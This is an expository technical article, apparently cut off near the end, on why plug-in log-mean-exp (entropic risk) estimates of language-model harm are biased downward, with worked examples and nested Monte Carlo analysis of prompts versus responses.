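# Jensen bias in log-mean-exp estimates of AI risk, and what nested Monte Carlo can do about it

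## Risk measures that take the logarithm of an average

A risk measure is a rule that turns a distribution of possible losses into one number. The simplest is the average loss, but it can be the same for a system that does slight damage every day and one that does terrible damage once in thirty years. Actuaries, control engineers and, more recently, people who train language models have therefore turned to rules that give extra weight to large losses. One family of these rules takes the exponential of each loss, averages the results, and takes the logarithm of that average. These rules are mathematically convenient, but estimating them from a sample in the obvious way gives a number that is, on average, too low. This shortfall is called Jensen bias, after the inequality that explains it.

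### A tester who wants one number

A language model generates text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. To measure how dangerous a model's answers to a prompt are, a tester samples many answers, has a judge (usually another model) score each one for harm, and combines the scores into a single number.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 requests from each of five safety-trained models. The requests came from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse. A response counted as harmful if the judge scored it at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Llama-3.1-8B always took the most probable next word, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 random draws per request, it produced at least one harmful response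 to 74.0% of them. For Qwen2.5-7B the two figures were 1.6% and 63.9%. Two models that tie when tested on one answer per request can therefore differ considerably in how many requests eventually produce a harmful response.

The loss L is a number assigned to each response, with larger values for worse responses. Its expectation, E[L], is the average over all the responses the model might give, weighted by their probabilities. Its variance, Var(L), is the expected squared distance of L from E[L]. The tester can't observe E[L] and sees only the sample mean, the ordinary average of L over the n responses drawn. An estimate is biased if its average over many repetitions of the whole test differs from the true value. The sample mean is an unbiased estimate of E[L] because its overestimates and underestimates cancel on average. A plug-in estimate replaces each true expectation in a formula with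 a sample mean.

We use one numerical example throughout. A model gives a harmful response with probability 0.0001. A harmful response has loss 1, any other response has loss 0, and the tester draws 1,000 responses. The expected loss is 0.0001, which is not very informative if the harm is, for example, working instructions for a weapon.

### Entropic risk

The entropic risk of a loss is

(1/λ) log E[exp(λL)],

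where log is the natural logarithm and λ, the risk aversion, is a positive number that sets how much weight large losses get. It is convenient to write W = exp(λL) for the exponentiated loss of a single response and μ = E[W] for its true average, so that the entropic risk is (log μ)/λ. The unscaled quantity, log μ, is a log-mean-exp.

In the one-in-10,000 case with λ = 10, a harmless response has W = 1 and a harmful one has W = e¹⁰, about 22,026. The average is μ = 0.9999 + 2.2026 = 3.2025. Its logarithm is 1.164, and dividing by λ gives an entropic risk of 0.116. More than two thirds of μ comes from harmful responses, which occur on average once in 10,000 draws.

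Entropic risk tends to the mean loss as λ approaches 0, and to the worst possible loss as λ grows without limit. *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing* (Cominetti and Torrico, 2013) states both limits in this loss form. If the worst loss, b, has positive probability p, then μ lies between p·exp(λb) and exp(λb), so the entropic risk lies between b + (log p)/λ and b. Because log p is fixed, these bounds converge as λ grows, which gives the upper limit. For a one-in-10,000 harm, log p is −9.21, and λ has to reach roughly 9 before the harm makes much difference to the result.

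For small λ there is a useful approximation. Write Y = L − E[L], which has mean zero. Then E[exp(λY)] is 1 + (λ²/2)Var(L) plus terms of order λ³. Taking the logarithm, dividing by λ and putting the mean back gives

entropic risk ≈ E[L] + (λ/2) Var(L).

*Restricted Entropic and Quadratic Hedging in the Small-Risk-Aversion Limit* (2026) credits the expansion to the economist John Pratt and proves a version that holds uniformly over a set of trading strategies. *RASR* (2022), a paper on risk-averse planning, notes that the formula is exact for a normally distributed loss. For rare severe harms, it is badly misleading to read entropic risk as the mean plus a penalty for spread, which is how people often explain it using the expansion. The running case shows this once λ varies.

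| λ | Entropic risk | Mean plus λ/2 times variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000105 | 0.000105 |
| 1 | 0.000172 | 0.000150 |
| 5 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 0.116 | 0.0006 |
| 20 | 0.539 | 0.0011 |
| 100 | 0.908 | 0.0051 |

At λ = 10, the approximation is too small by a factor of almost 200. A rare yes-or-no event has a tiny variance, and nearly all of its entropic risk comes from the higher-order terms that the expansion drops.

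Economists read the value 0.116 as a certainty equivalent, the sure loss c that a decision-maker finds exactly as bad as the gamble. If the decision-maker's displeasure at a loss x is exp(λx), the exponential utility function with its sign reversed, then exp(λc) = E[exp(λL)], and solving for c gives the entropic risk. A tester who sets λ = 10 therefore treats a one-in-10,000 chance of the full harm as being as bad as a sure loss of about an eighth of it. Some people will find that reasonable when the harm is a catastrophe but absurd when it is only a rude remark. The mathematics does not determine λ, which is probably the best reason to hesitate before using the measure at all.

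The entropic risk can also be read as a penalized worst case. Suppose an adversary can change the probabilities of the model's responses, with a penalty of 1/λ for each unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) from the original distribution. The entropic risk is the largest value the adversary can achieve for expected loss minus this penalty. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) derives the same identity for rewards, with the signs reversed. In the running example, the adversary's best choice raises the probability of harm from 0.0001 to 0.69.

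Entropic risk also adds up over independent losses. If X and Y are independent, E[exp(λ(X+Y))] is a product, and the logarithm turns it into a sum. Cominetti and Torrico, who study how drivers choose routes, show what can go wrong with a risk measure that lacks this property. If a driver scores each road by its mean travel time plus one standard deviation, a road with mean 11 and variance 1 scores 12 and beats a road with mean 10 and variance 5, which scores about 12.24. But if both roads lead to the same independent stretch, with mean 10 and variance 2, the totals are about 22.73 and 22.65, and the driver prefers the second road. They prove that, within several standard classes of risk measure, only the entropic ones avoid such reversals. For the tester, additivity means the entropic risk of the summed losses from a hundred independent responses is a hundred times that of one.

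Other quantities in AI work have the same form. The logarithm of a prompt's harm probability is the log of the average of a variable that is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of a text can be the log of a sum over hidden steps that lead to it, as in *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026), where a diffusion language model can reach the same finished text by many routes of filling in words. The "soft value" in training with a Kullback–Leibler penalty is a log-mean-exp of rewards, by the identity just described.

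### Why the plug-in estimate is too low

The tester does not know μ, but can estimate it with W̄, the mean of W over the n sampled responses, and report (log W̄)/λ. W̄ is an unbiased estimate of μ, but taking its logarithm introduces bias.

Jensen's inequality states that for a concave function f, one whose graph bends downwards, the average of f(X) is at most f of the average of X. The logarithm is concave, so its graph lies below each of its tangent lines. The tangent at μ gives the whole proof:

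1. log W̄ ≤ log μ + (W̄ − μ)/μ, whatever value W̄ takes.
2. Averaging over repetitions of the test, E[log W̄] ≤ log μ + (E[W̄] − μ)/μ = log μ, because E[W̄] = μ.
3. Dividing by λ, the average plug-in estimate is at most the true entropic risk.

The inequality is strict unless W̄ is the same in every test. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (Sadana, Delage and Georghiou, 2024) gives the same argument for a sample of past insurance losses. The proof holds for any n and does not require the samples to be independent. A larger sample reduces the bias but does not change its sign.

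A sample of two is small enough to work out by hand. Let λ = 1, and let W be 1 or 9 with equal probability, so the loss is 0 or 2.197. Then μ = 5 and the true entropic risk is log 5 = 1.609.

| Two draws of W | Probability | W̄ | log W̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| one of each | 1/2 | 5 | 1.609 |
| 9 and 9 | 1/4 | 9 | 2.197 |

The average of W̄ is 5, which equals μ, but the average of log W̄ is 1.354, which is 0.255 below log μ. A low W̄ and a high W̄ both miss μ by 4 units, but the low one lowers the logarithm by 1.609, while the high one raises it by only 0.588. The estimate is therefore too low on average over tests, though a single test can still come out too high, as happens here a quarter of the time.

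With a single draw, the plug-in estimate (log exp(λL))/λ equals L. A tester who draws one response per test and averages the results over many tests is therefore estimating the expected loss, without any risk aversion, whatever the value of λ. In the two-value example, the average estimate is 1.099 with one draw per test and 1.354 with two, and it rises towards 1.609 as the number of draws per test grows.

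Plug-in estimates err downwards on average, which is a safety problem because it makes a system look safer than it is. An upward error would instead lead a careless tester to hold back an acceptable system. The downward bias also gives developers an incentive to test less, since less testing produces a better expected score. Comparisons between models suffer too, because the size of the bias depends on the relative variance of W, Var(W)/μ². Risk can be understated more for a model whose harm sits in rare extreme responses than for one whose harm is evenly spread. Writing the measure for rewards does not help. For a reward R, the formula is −(1/λ) log E[exp(−λR)], and the minus sign reverses the error, so the plug-in estimate makes the reward look better than it is.

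### Where entropic risk is in use

Insurers have the longest-standing practical reason to care about this bias. An insurer who charges a premium π to cover a random loss has entropic risk equal to that of the loss, minus π. The premium that brings this to zero is therefore the entropic risk of the loss, which actuaries call the exponential premium. Sadana and colleagues simulated insurers who set the premium from 50 to 500 past losses, drawn from a gamma distribution with mean 2.4. At a risk aversion of 2, the correct premium is about 3.27. Over 10,000 repetitions, the more risk-averse insurers set their premiums markedly too low, even with 500 losses. The gamma distribution has a fairly light tail, but Sadana and colleagues point out that exponentiating a light-tailed loss can produce a heavy-tailed one, and the premium is estimated from the sample mean of the exponentiated losses.

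In control theory, the study of how to steer a system whose behaviour is partly random, the measure dates to a 1972 paper by Ronald Howard and James Matheson. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, call it the most widely used functional in risk-sensitive dynamic decision making, mainly because it stays tractable. "Risk-sensitive" is now a common synonym for it. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, describe risk-averse methods in general as a bridge between planning for the average and planning for the worst case, and the two limits of λ fit that description closely.

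Researchers have more recently used entropic risk in language-model training. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) applies it to the losses on stretches of text during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of fitting a model to people's judgements, so that training concentrates on the stretches with the highest loss. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, train on convex risk measures, a class that includes the entropic one, because two models can have the same expected performance even if one is occasionally catastrophic and the other never is. In their method, the bias in plug-in risk estimates leaves an error in training that smaller optimisation steps do not remove and that does the most harm when samples are few. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large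 Language Models* (2025) instead uses the exponential to seek out unusually high rewards, so that the model explores more.

Training meant to prevent harm usually uses a different measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over a fixed worst fraction of cases. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced one such method, which its successor, *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), also describes. The 2025 paper mentions an entropic relative of CVaR only as future work. CVaR is easier to explain than λ, but it can be insensitive to very rare harms. In the one-in-10,000 case, the worst 5% of responses are almost all harmless, and their average loss is 0.002.

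A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no published AI safety evaluation that reports the entropic risk of a model's outputs. Evaluations mostly report expectations. One such expectation is the attack success rate, the proportion of attack prompts that draw out harmful content, which *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) uses alongside a severity-weighted score. *Expected Harm* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2026) weights the severity of a harmful answer by the likelihood that somebody carries it out, which is also an average.

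*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) comes closest to being an exception. It applies a framework to eleven models and 901 socially sensitive prompts, and uses a log-mean-exp, with a setting equivalent to λ = 5, only to merge three judges' scores of the same response. The three judges are the whole population, so nothing has to be estimated and no Jensen bias arises. Across prompts, *SHARP* converts each harm score to a logarithm before averaging, the reverse of the order in entropic risk. Its headline figure is the CVaR of the worst 5% of prompts.

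## What happens when the harm is too rare to appear in the sample

In the running example, λ = 10, the probability of harm is one in 10,000, and the true log μ is 1.164. W is either 1 or about 22,026, so the plug-in estimate log W̄ depends only on how many of the 1,000 sampled responses are harmful. That number follows a binomial distribution.

| Harmful responses in the sample | Probability | W̄ | log W̄ |
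|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.48% | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 9.05% | 23.03 | 3.14 |
| 2 | 0.45% | 45.05 | 3.81 |
| 3 or more | 0.02% | 67.08 or more | 4.21 or more |

Over repeated tests, the last column averages 0.302, so the Jensen bias is −0.862. Dividing by λ gives an average entropic risk estimate of 0.030, against a true value of 0.116. No single test comes close to the true value. Nine in ten give a risk estimate of exactly zero, and nearly all the others overshoot log μ by about 2. W̄ is still unbiased, with an average of 3.2025, but most of that average comes from the few tests where W̄ is 23 or more.

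The downward bias comes entirely from tests without a harmful response. Their estimates are too low by 1.164, and they make up 90.5% of all tests, so they contribute −1.053 to the bias. Estimates from the remaining tests are too high by 2.01 on average, which adds 0.191 and leaves a total bias of −0.862.

### Where the standard approximation breaks down

The usual way to gauge Jensen bias is a second-order expansion. Let x = (W̄ − μ)/μ be the relative error of W̄. Then log W̄ = log μ + log(1 + x), and for small x, log(1 + x) is close to x − x²/2. The average of x is zero and the average of x² is Var(W)/(nμ²), which gives

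bias ≈ −Var(W)/(2nμ²).

In the running case the relative variance, Var(W)/μ², is about 4,730, and the formula predicts a bias of −2.36. A bias that large is impossible because W is never below 1, so log W̄ is never negative and its average can be at most 1.164 below the true value.

The expansion fails on the tests that do contain a harmful response. With one such response, x is 6.19 and log(1 + x) is 1.97, but x − x²/2 is −12.97. The expansion turns an overestimate of about 2 into an underestimate of about 13, and tests of this kind account for almost two thirds of the predicted bias.

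| Responses | Chance of no harmful response | Average estimate of log μ | True bias | Predicted bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 0.001 | −1.163 | −2,365 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 0.054 | −1.110 | −23.6 |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 0.302 | −0.862 | −2.36 |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 0.907 | −0.257 | −0.236 |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 1.140 | −0.024 | −0.024 |

The first thousand responses remove only about a quarter of the bias. The formula becomes usable at around 10,000 responses, where the tester can expect one to be harmful, and accurate at 100,000. If the harm were ten times rarer and e^λ ten times larger, μ would hardly change, and the biases would be nearly the same at ten times the sample size.

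The estimate also depends on when the tester takes the logarithm. Taking the logarithm of the mean for each of ten batches of 1,000 responses gives an average of 0.302. If the tester pools the same 10,000 responses and takes one logarithm of their mean, the result is 0.907 on average.

### The estimate follows the worst response in the sample

A sum of n exponentials is at least as large as its largest term and at most n times as large. If L_max is the largest loss in the sample, it follows that

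L_max − (log n)/λ ≤ (log W̄)/λ ≤ L_max.

In a test with one harmful response, that response supplies 95.7% of the sum, and log W̄ = 3.14 is close to its lower limit of 10 − log 1,000 = 3.09. If a test has no harmful responses, L_max and the estimate are both 0 for every λ. Raising λ from 10 to 100 to be more cautious increases the true entropic risk from 0.116 to 0.908, but nine tests in ten still give an estimate of zero.

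Rohwer, Angeletti and Touchette (2015), in *Convergence of large deviation estimators*, call this behaviour the linearization effect. For large λ, the estimated log-mean-exp becomes a straight line in λ with slope L_max, whatever the shape of the true curve. They work out how large λ can be, for a given sample size, before this happens. Most of E[exp(λL)] comes from losses near the point x where exp(λx) times the probability density of x is greatest, and this point moves outwards as λ grows. The estimate is good up to the critical λ at which the point leaves the range that n draws usually cover, and it fails above that λ.

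For a normally distributed loss with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, losses near x = λ contribute most to the mean of exp(λx), and the largest of n draws is near √(2 log n). The critical λ, where these two values are equal, is about 3.7 for a thousand draws and 5.3 for a million. Raising it to 10 would take about 5 × 10²¹ draws. Rohwer and colleagues also derive that the critical λ grows with the square root of log n. If the loss has an exponential tail, more data do not raise the critical λ. Above a fixed λ, the true value is infinite, but any finite sample still gives a finite estimate.

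Ordinary error bars stop working at half the critical λ, because the variance of W involves E[exp(2λL)]. Between that point and the critical λ, the estimate still converges, but its errors do not follow a normal distribution. Rohwer and colleagues suggest getting better error bars in this range by splitting a large sample into smaller ones and averaging their estimates. For rare harms, if the tester reports that average as the result, the better error bars do not make up for the added bias, as the comparison of batches with pooled data shows.

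The effect also appears in laboratory data. In *Convergence to the asymptotic large deviation limit*, Debiossac, Kiesel and Lutz (2023) trapped a silica particle 295 nanometres across with a laser, applied a delayed feedback force, and recorded the particle for 1,000 seconds at each of 19 delays. The work done on the particle and the heat it exchanged had the same average, but the heat had broader tails, and its log-mean-exp estimates converged over a much smaller range of λ. Two language models with the same average harm score could differ in the same way. In the experiment, the estimator also produced numbers at settings where the true quantity does not exist.

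Harm scores usually have a ceiling, which should help. Entropic risk tends to the worst possible loss as λ grows, so with a ceiling the straight line is correct for large λ. Ragone and Bouchet (2019) make the same point in *Computation of extremes values of time averaged observables in climate models*, a study of heat waves. Rohwer and colleagues tested a yes-or-no variable with probability 0.4 and got accurate estimates for all λ from only 20 draws. They say the estimate behaves correctly at large λ once the sample contains at least one 0 and one 1.

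In the running example, which is the same distribution with a probability of 0.0001, the first 1 takes 10,000 draws on average to appear. Even after it appears, only the slope of the estimate in λ is right. If one response in a sample of 1,000 is harmful, the estimated harm probability is 0.001, ten times the true value, and for large λ the estimate of log μ is about 2.3 too high. An upper limit on the loss is therefore much less reassuring when the model rarely reaches it.

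### The same bias in measurements of free energy

Physicists ran into this problem when they tried to measure free energy differences. The free energy difference between two states of a system is the least work needed to take it from one to the other at constant temperature. Real processes waste some work, by an amount that varies from run to run. Jarzynski's equality, named after the physicist Christopher Jarzynski, recovers the free energy difference ΔF from these wasteful runs:

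ΔF = −(1/β) log E[exp(−β × work)],

where β is the inverse temperature. This is the reward form of entropic risk, with work as the reward and β as λ, so an estimate from a finite number of runs is too high on average.

Suárez, Silbey and Oppenheim (2012), in *Phase transition in the Jarzynski estimator of free energy differences*, start from the fact that this bias never grows as the number of runs increases. The same is true of every log-mean-exp, because the logarithm is concave. The mean of n + 1 values equals the average of the n + 1 means that each leave one value out, so its logarithm is at least the average of the logarithms of those smaller means. Each smaller mean has the same distribution as the mean of an ordinary sample of n. With a single run, the bias equals the average wasted work.

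The decline can nevertheless be very slow. For normally distributed work with variance σ², in units of thermal energy, Suárez and colleagues give a critical number of runs, n_c = exp(σ²/2). In the limit of large σ, the bias is zero above n_c, and below it the bias is a fraction

(1 − √(log n / log n_c))²

of its single-run value. In smaller systems the change is more gradual. A process that wastes one unit of thermal energy on average needs about 3 runs. One that wastes five needs 149, one that wastes ten needs 22,027, and one that wastes twenty needs about 485 million. Normally distributed errors require the square of these numbers.

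For the process that wastes twenty units, the formula gives a bias of 3.4 units after 1,000 runs and 2.9 after 2,000. *Nonequilibrium fluctuations in small systems* (2007) proves that the bias falls as 1/n for large n, so far above the critical number, doubling the runs would halve the remaining bias. The paper describes the behaviour at intermediate n as more complicated, as it is in the running case between 1 and 10,000 responses.

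Jarzynski's *Rare events and the convergence of exponentially averaged work values* separates the "typical" runs, which an experimenter ordinarily sees, from the "dominant" runs, which contribute most to the average. Suppose gas fills a box and a piston moves very quickly into the right half. Typically it strikes about half the particles. In the dominant runs, every particle starts in the left half, so the piston strikes none. With 20 particles this happens about once in a million runs, and with 100 particles an experimenter will never see it. In general, the number of runs needed for the average to converge grows exponentially with the work wasted when the process runs in reverse. Harmful responses are dominant in the same sense, because one response in 10,000 supplies 69% of μ.

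In *The sample size required in importance sampling*, Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) find that using draws from one distribution to estimate averages under another requires a sample size of roughly the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. For log μ, the second distribution weights each response by W, and harm has probability 0.69 under it. The divergence is about 5.7, which suggests that 300 responses would be enough.

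That figure is far too low. The rule works when the logarithm of the weight W/μ stays near its average, but here the logarithm is 8.8 for a harmful response and −1.2 for a harmless one. The full theorem allows for such a spread, but it gives a very wide range of possible sample sizes.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rule with an exact condition. Applied to log μ, the condition is that n must be large compared with W/μ for a response drawn from the weighted distribution. A harmful response has W/μ = 6,878, so n has to be several times that. For the harm probability p, Beh and colleagues show that the relative error of plain sampling vanishes only if np, the expected number of harmful responses, grows without limit.

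### The logarithm of a harm probability

When the tester wants the logarithm of a harm probability, W is 0 for a harmless response, so the estimate is minus infinity if every sampled response is harmless. Van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020) analyse this case in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, because they fit models of human decisions by simulation and need the log of the probability that a simulated answer matches a real one.

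In fixed sampling, the researcher chooses the number of draws n in advance, counts m hits, and reports log(m/n). If m is 0, the estimate is minus infinity. This can happen at any sample size unless p is 1, so the average estimate is minus infinity and the bias is infinite. A common repair is to report log((m + 1)/(n + 1)) instead. In the running case, a test with no harmful responses then gives −6.91, whereas the true log p is −9.21.

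After the repair, the estimate is too high instead of too low. Its average is −6.84, which is 2.37 above the true value and corresponds to a harm probability about ten times the true one. Van Opheusden and colleagues show that for small p and large n, this bias depends only on a = np. The bias equals the average of log(m + 1) minus log a, where m has a Poisson distribution with mean a.

| Expected number of harmful responses, np | Bias of the repaired estimate of log p |
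|---|---|
| 0.01 | +4.61 |
| 0.1 | +2.37 |
| 1 | +0.57 |
| 10 | +0.05 |

An upward error has little to do with the model under test, though it may look safe. A model with a harm probability of one in a hundred million would almost always get the same −6.91. Van Opheusden and colleagues compare the situation to losing the first 100 bets on a slot machine. The gambler can conclude that the chance of winning is probably below 1%, but cannot tell 0.1% from 0.01% or from zero. The difference hardly matters for the decision to stop playing, because the expected winnings are proportional to the chance of a win, but the logarithm of that chance varies enormously across these cases.

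"Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling" shows that the information in the sample about log p shrinks in proportion to np. When np is far below 1, the estimate therefore reflects the correction used to avoid taking the log of zero, not the data, whichever correction is chosen. A single observation with p at or below 1/(2n) shifts the log-likelihood of a whole data set by at least one unit. Taking n much larger than 1/p would solve the problem, but choosing such an n requires already knowing roughly what p is. The paper's remedy, inverse binomial sampling, is to keep drawing until the first hit.

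### Warning signs and their blind spot

A tester might try two checks to detect an unreliable estimate. The first is the largest term's share of the sum. Ragone and Bouchet use this check on simulated European temperatures and reject any λ at which the share exceeds 50%, a threshold they call arbitrary. The second is the standard error of log W̄, which the tester gets by dividing the standard error of W̄ by W̄. In the running case, the two checks give the following results.

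| Harmful responses in the sample | Share of the largest term | Standard error of log W̄ | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0 | −1.16 |
| 1 | 95.7% | 0.96 | +1.97 |
| 2 | 48.9% | 0.69 | +2.64 |

The 50% rule rejects tests with exactly one harmful response but accepts those with two, whose estimates are further from the truth. It also accepts the 90.5% of tests with none, where both checks take their best possible values. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn in general against using the sample variance to judge convergence. The tests with no harmful responses are an extreme example, since all 1,000 values of W equal 1 and their variance is zero.

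Debiossac and colleagues use a subtler check, which Rohwer and colleagues proposed. They split the data into blocks, estimate the slope of the log-mean-exp in each block, and look for the λ at which these slopes differ most. In their experiment the resulting limits for work agreed well with theory. In a sample without harm the slope is zero in every block and for every λ, so the slopes never differ. Resampling does not help either. Sadana and colleagues found that ordinary bootstrap estimates, which redraw from the observed losses, still understate risk because the extreme losses are missing from the sample.

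A model that never causes harm would produce the same 1,000 values, so the tester cannot tell the two models apart using any statistic computed from them.

With no harmful response in 1,000, the tester can still report a 95% upper confidence limit of about 0.003 for the harm probability. If the tester knows that the unseen harm has λL = 10, log μ could be between 0 and 4.20, and the entropic risk between 0 and 0.42. That range contains the true value of 0.116, but it is too wide to distinguish a harmless model from one more than three times as risky as the model in the example. To narrow it, the tester needs many more responses or a sampling method that makes the harm common.

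## Nested Monte Carlo: many prompts, several responses to each

The running example has a single prompt. Users send many different requests, so a real test uses many prompts, and the tester draws several responses to each. Let N be the number of prompts (the outer samples) and M the number of responses to each prompt (the inner samples). Nested Monte Carlo averages the M results for each prompt, applies a nonlinear function such as the logarithm to each average, and then averages the N outputs. Statisticians use the same scheme to predict how informative an experiment will be, and *Fast Bayesian experimental design* (2017) calls it double-loop Monte Carlo.

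Nested Monte Carlo is a way of arranging samples and a rule for dividing a budget between prompts and responses, but it does not remove Jensen bias. In *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2018) prove that when the function applied to the inner averages is strictly concave, as the logarithm is, and those averages are noisy, the estimate is too low on average for every finite number of responses per prompt, M. Sampling more responses per prompt reduces this bias at a rate that the theory gives, but sampling more prompts does not change it. Whether a tester needs nesting depends on the risk figure the test is meant to produce.

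### Three figures from the same responses

Let X be a randomly drawn prompt, m(X) the average loss L over all the responses the model might give to it, and μ(X) the average of W = exp(λL) over the same responses. A tester with N × M scored responses could report any of three figures.

- Figure A is log E[W]. The tester pools all NM values of W and takes one logarithm of their mean.
- Figure B is E[log μ(X)]. The tester takes the logarithm of the mean of W for each prompt and averages these logarithms over prompts.
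- Figure C is log E[exp(λm(X))]. The tester averages the loss for each prompt, exponentiates λ times that average, and takes the logarithm of the mean over prompts.

Dividing by λ puts each figure on the scale of the loss. By Jensen's inequality, neither B nor C can exceed A, and how far each falls below A depends on where the harm occurs. In each row of the next table, λ = 10 and one response in 10,000 is harmful overall.

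| Where the harm lies | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt, in 1 response out of 10,000 | 1.164 | 1.164 | 0.001 |
| 1 prompt in 100, in 1 response out of 100 | 1.164 | 0.054 | 0.001 |
| 1 prompt in 10,000, in every response | 1.164 | 0.001 | 1.164 |

Figure B is risk-neutral across prompts, so it gives little weight to a few very dangerous ones. Figure C is risk-neutral across responses to the same prompt, so it gives almost no weight to a harm that any prompt can occasionally produce. In the middle row, both are far below A. A tester who worries about rare severe harm, whether it comes from an unlucky prompt or an unlucky response, should report A.

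### Nested entropic risk with one λ needs no nesting

A cautious tester might want to be risk-averse at both levels, and so compute the entropic risk of each prompt and then the entropic risk of those N risks. If λ is the same at both levels, the result is figure A divided by λ. The proof takes four lines:

1. The entropic risk of prompt X is r(X) = (1/λ) log μ(X).
2. Therefore exp(λr(X)) = μ(X), because the exponential undoes the logarithm.
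3. Averaging over prompts gives E[exp(λr(X))] = E[μ(X)] = E[W].
4. Taking the logarithm and dividing by λ gives (1/λ) log E[W].

The same cancellation happens in the sample. If every prompt has M responses, the two-level plug-in estimate exactly equals the pooled one, so it has the same bias. *RASR* calls this identity the tower property and notes that plain expectation also has it but CVaR does not. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) describes entropic risk as the only law-invariant risk measure (one that depends only on the probabilities of the losses) with this property. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) states the result for convex measures and a constant risk aversion.

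If λ differs between the levels, step 2 fails and the nesting remains. Figures B and C show the two extreme cases, with zero risk aversion over prompts in B and over responses in C. Intermediate cases occur in practice. *Multistage Conditional Compositional Optimization* (2026) gives the example of pension planning, where risk aversion may change from one period to the next. The training method of Horwitz and colleagues allows separate risk measures over prompts, sampled responses, groups such as annotators, and the responses of an opposing model. Any of the four can be a plain average, and their main analysis applies risk aversion only to the opponent.

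### The bias in each figure

The pooled estimate of A takes one logarithm of one mean, so it is too low on average. Responses to the same prompt resemble each other, however, and the second-order expansion has to allow for that. With μ = E[W],

bias of A ≈ −(1/(2μ²)) × [Var(μ(X))/N + E[Var(W|X)]/(NM)].

The first term comes from differences between prompts and the second from differences between responses to the same prompt. Both go to zero as N grows, even if M stays at 1. Increasing M with N fixed shrinks only the second. *Escaping the Mode Lottery* (2026), which studies how many responses per prompt to use in training, splits variance in the same way and calls the first term a prompt floor.

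For B, the estimate is an average of N terms with the same distribution, so its expected value is that of a single term and N drops out:

bias of B = E[log W̄ − log μ(X)] ≈ −(1/(2M)) × E[Var(W|X)/μ(X)²],

where W̄ is the mean of W over the M responses to one prompt. The bias is negative and of order 1/M. It is the average of the one-prompt biases, and a million extra prompts would only measure that average more precisely. With M = 1 the estimate averages λ times the mean loss, as it did for a single draw.

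This kind of error can reverse a decision. In *Estimating systematic errors in Bayesian inversion using transport maps*, Casfor, Trunschke and colleagues (2026) maximise a figure of type B over a setting w. They compare it with a simpler version that averages the logarithm directly, as using one inner sample does. The simpler version is largest at w = 0, where their formula gives a true figure of −50.2. The true figure reaches its maximum of about −3.0 when w is close to 5 or −5. The simpler estimate was less noisy, which could make it look better.

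Figure C has two errors that pull in opposite directions. Let L̄ be the mean loss over M responses to a prompt. The exponential is convex, so noise in L̄ raises the average of exp(λL̄). The outer logarithm then lowers the result, as in A. The upward error has an exact form. The M responses are independent given the prompt, so

E[exp(λL̄) | X] = (E[exp((λ/M)L) | X])^M.

The right-hand side is exp(λ × the entropic risk of the prompt at risk aversion λ/M). As the number of prompts grows, with M responses to each, the estimate therefore tends to a nested entropic risk with risk aversion λ over prompts and λ/M over responses. At M = 1, this equals figure A by the tower property. If every prompt has the harm probability of the running example, the estimate of C tends to 1.164 with one response per prompt, 0.029 with two and 0.0017 with ten, while the true value is 0.0010.

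For larger samples, with σ²(X) the variance of the loss over responses to prompt X and ν = E[exp(λm(X))],

bias of C ≈ (λ²/(2M)) × E[exp(λm(X)) σ²(X)]/ν − Var(exp(λm(X)))/(2Nν²).

The two terms can cancel for particular values of N and M, but the tester cannot tell when they do. With many prompts and few responses, the upward error dominates, so the estimate errs on the side of caution. *Resolution-Aware Experimental Design under Partial Identifiability* (2026) deliberately uses this upward error when estimating a tail risk. The inner noise pushes up the average of a convex function, so a valid upper confidence limit computed from the noisy values also holds for the true average. The paper also warns that extra inner draws do not enlarge the outer sample, which determines the width of that limit.

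*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) studies a closely related quantity, which measures how much an experiment would teach if the assumed model were somewhat wrong. It takes an outer logarithm over nonlinear functions of inner averages, and its plug-in estimate is biased for any finite number of outer samples N and inner samples M. The paper's bound on the bias contains a term of order 1/√M that adding outer samples can't remove. In a regression test with M = 16, raising N from 16 to 256 reduced the average shortfall of a plain optimiser only from 0.327 to 0.282. With the same sample sizes, the shortfall of a method that spreads its choice over many designs fell from 0.077 to 0.018. Inner bias therefore can't fully explain the plain optimiser's poor results, and some of its shortfall must come from choosing the design whose noisy estimate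 happens to look best.

### How fast the error falls

Rainforth and colleagues treat the general problem of averaging f(γ(X)), where γ(X) is itself an average that has to be estimated from M samples. Figure B is the case where f is the logarithm and γ is μ. Their main theorem bounds the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. If f is Lipschitz, meaning that its slope never exceeds some fixed limit, the squared error is of order

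1/N + 1/M.

If f is also smooth, with a limit on its curvature, the order improves to

1/N + 1/M².

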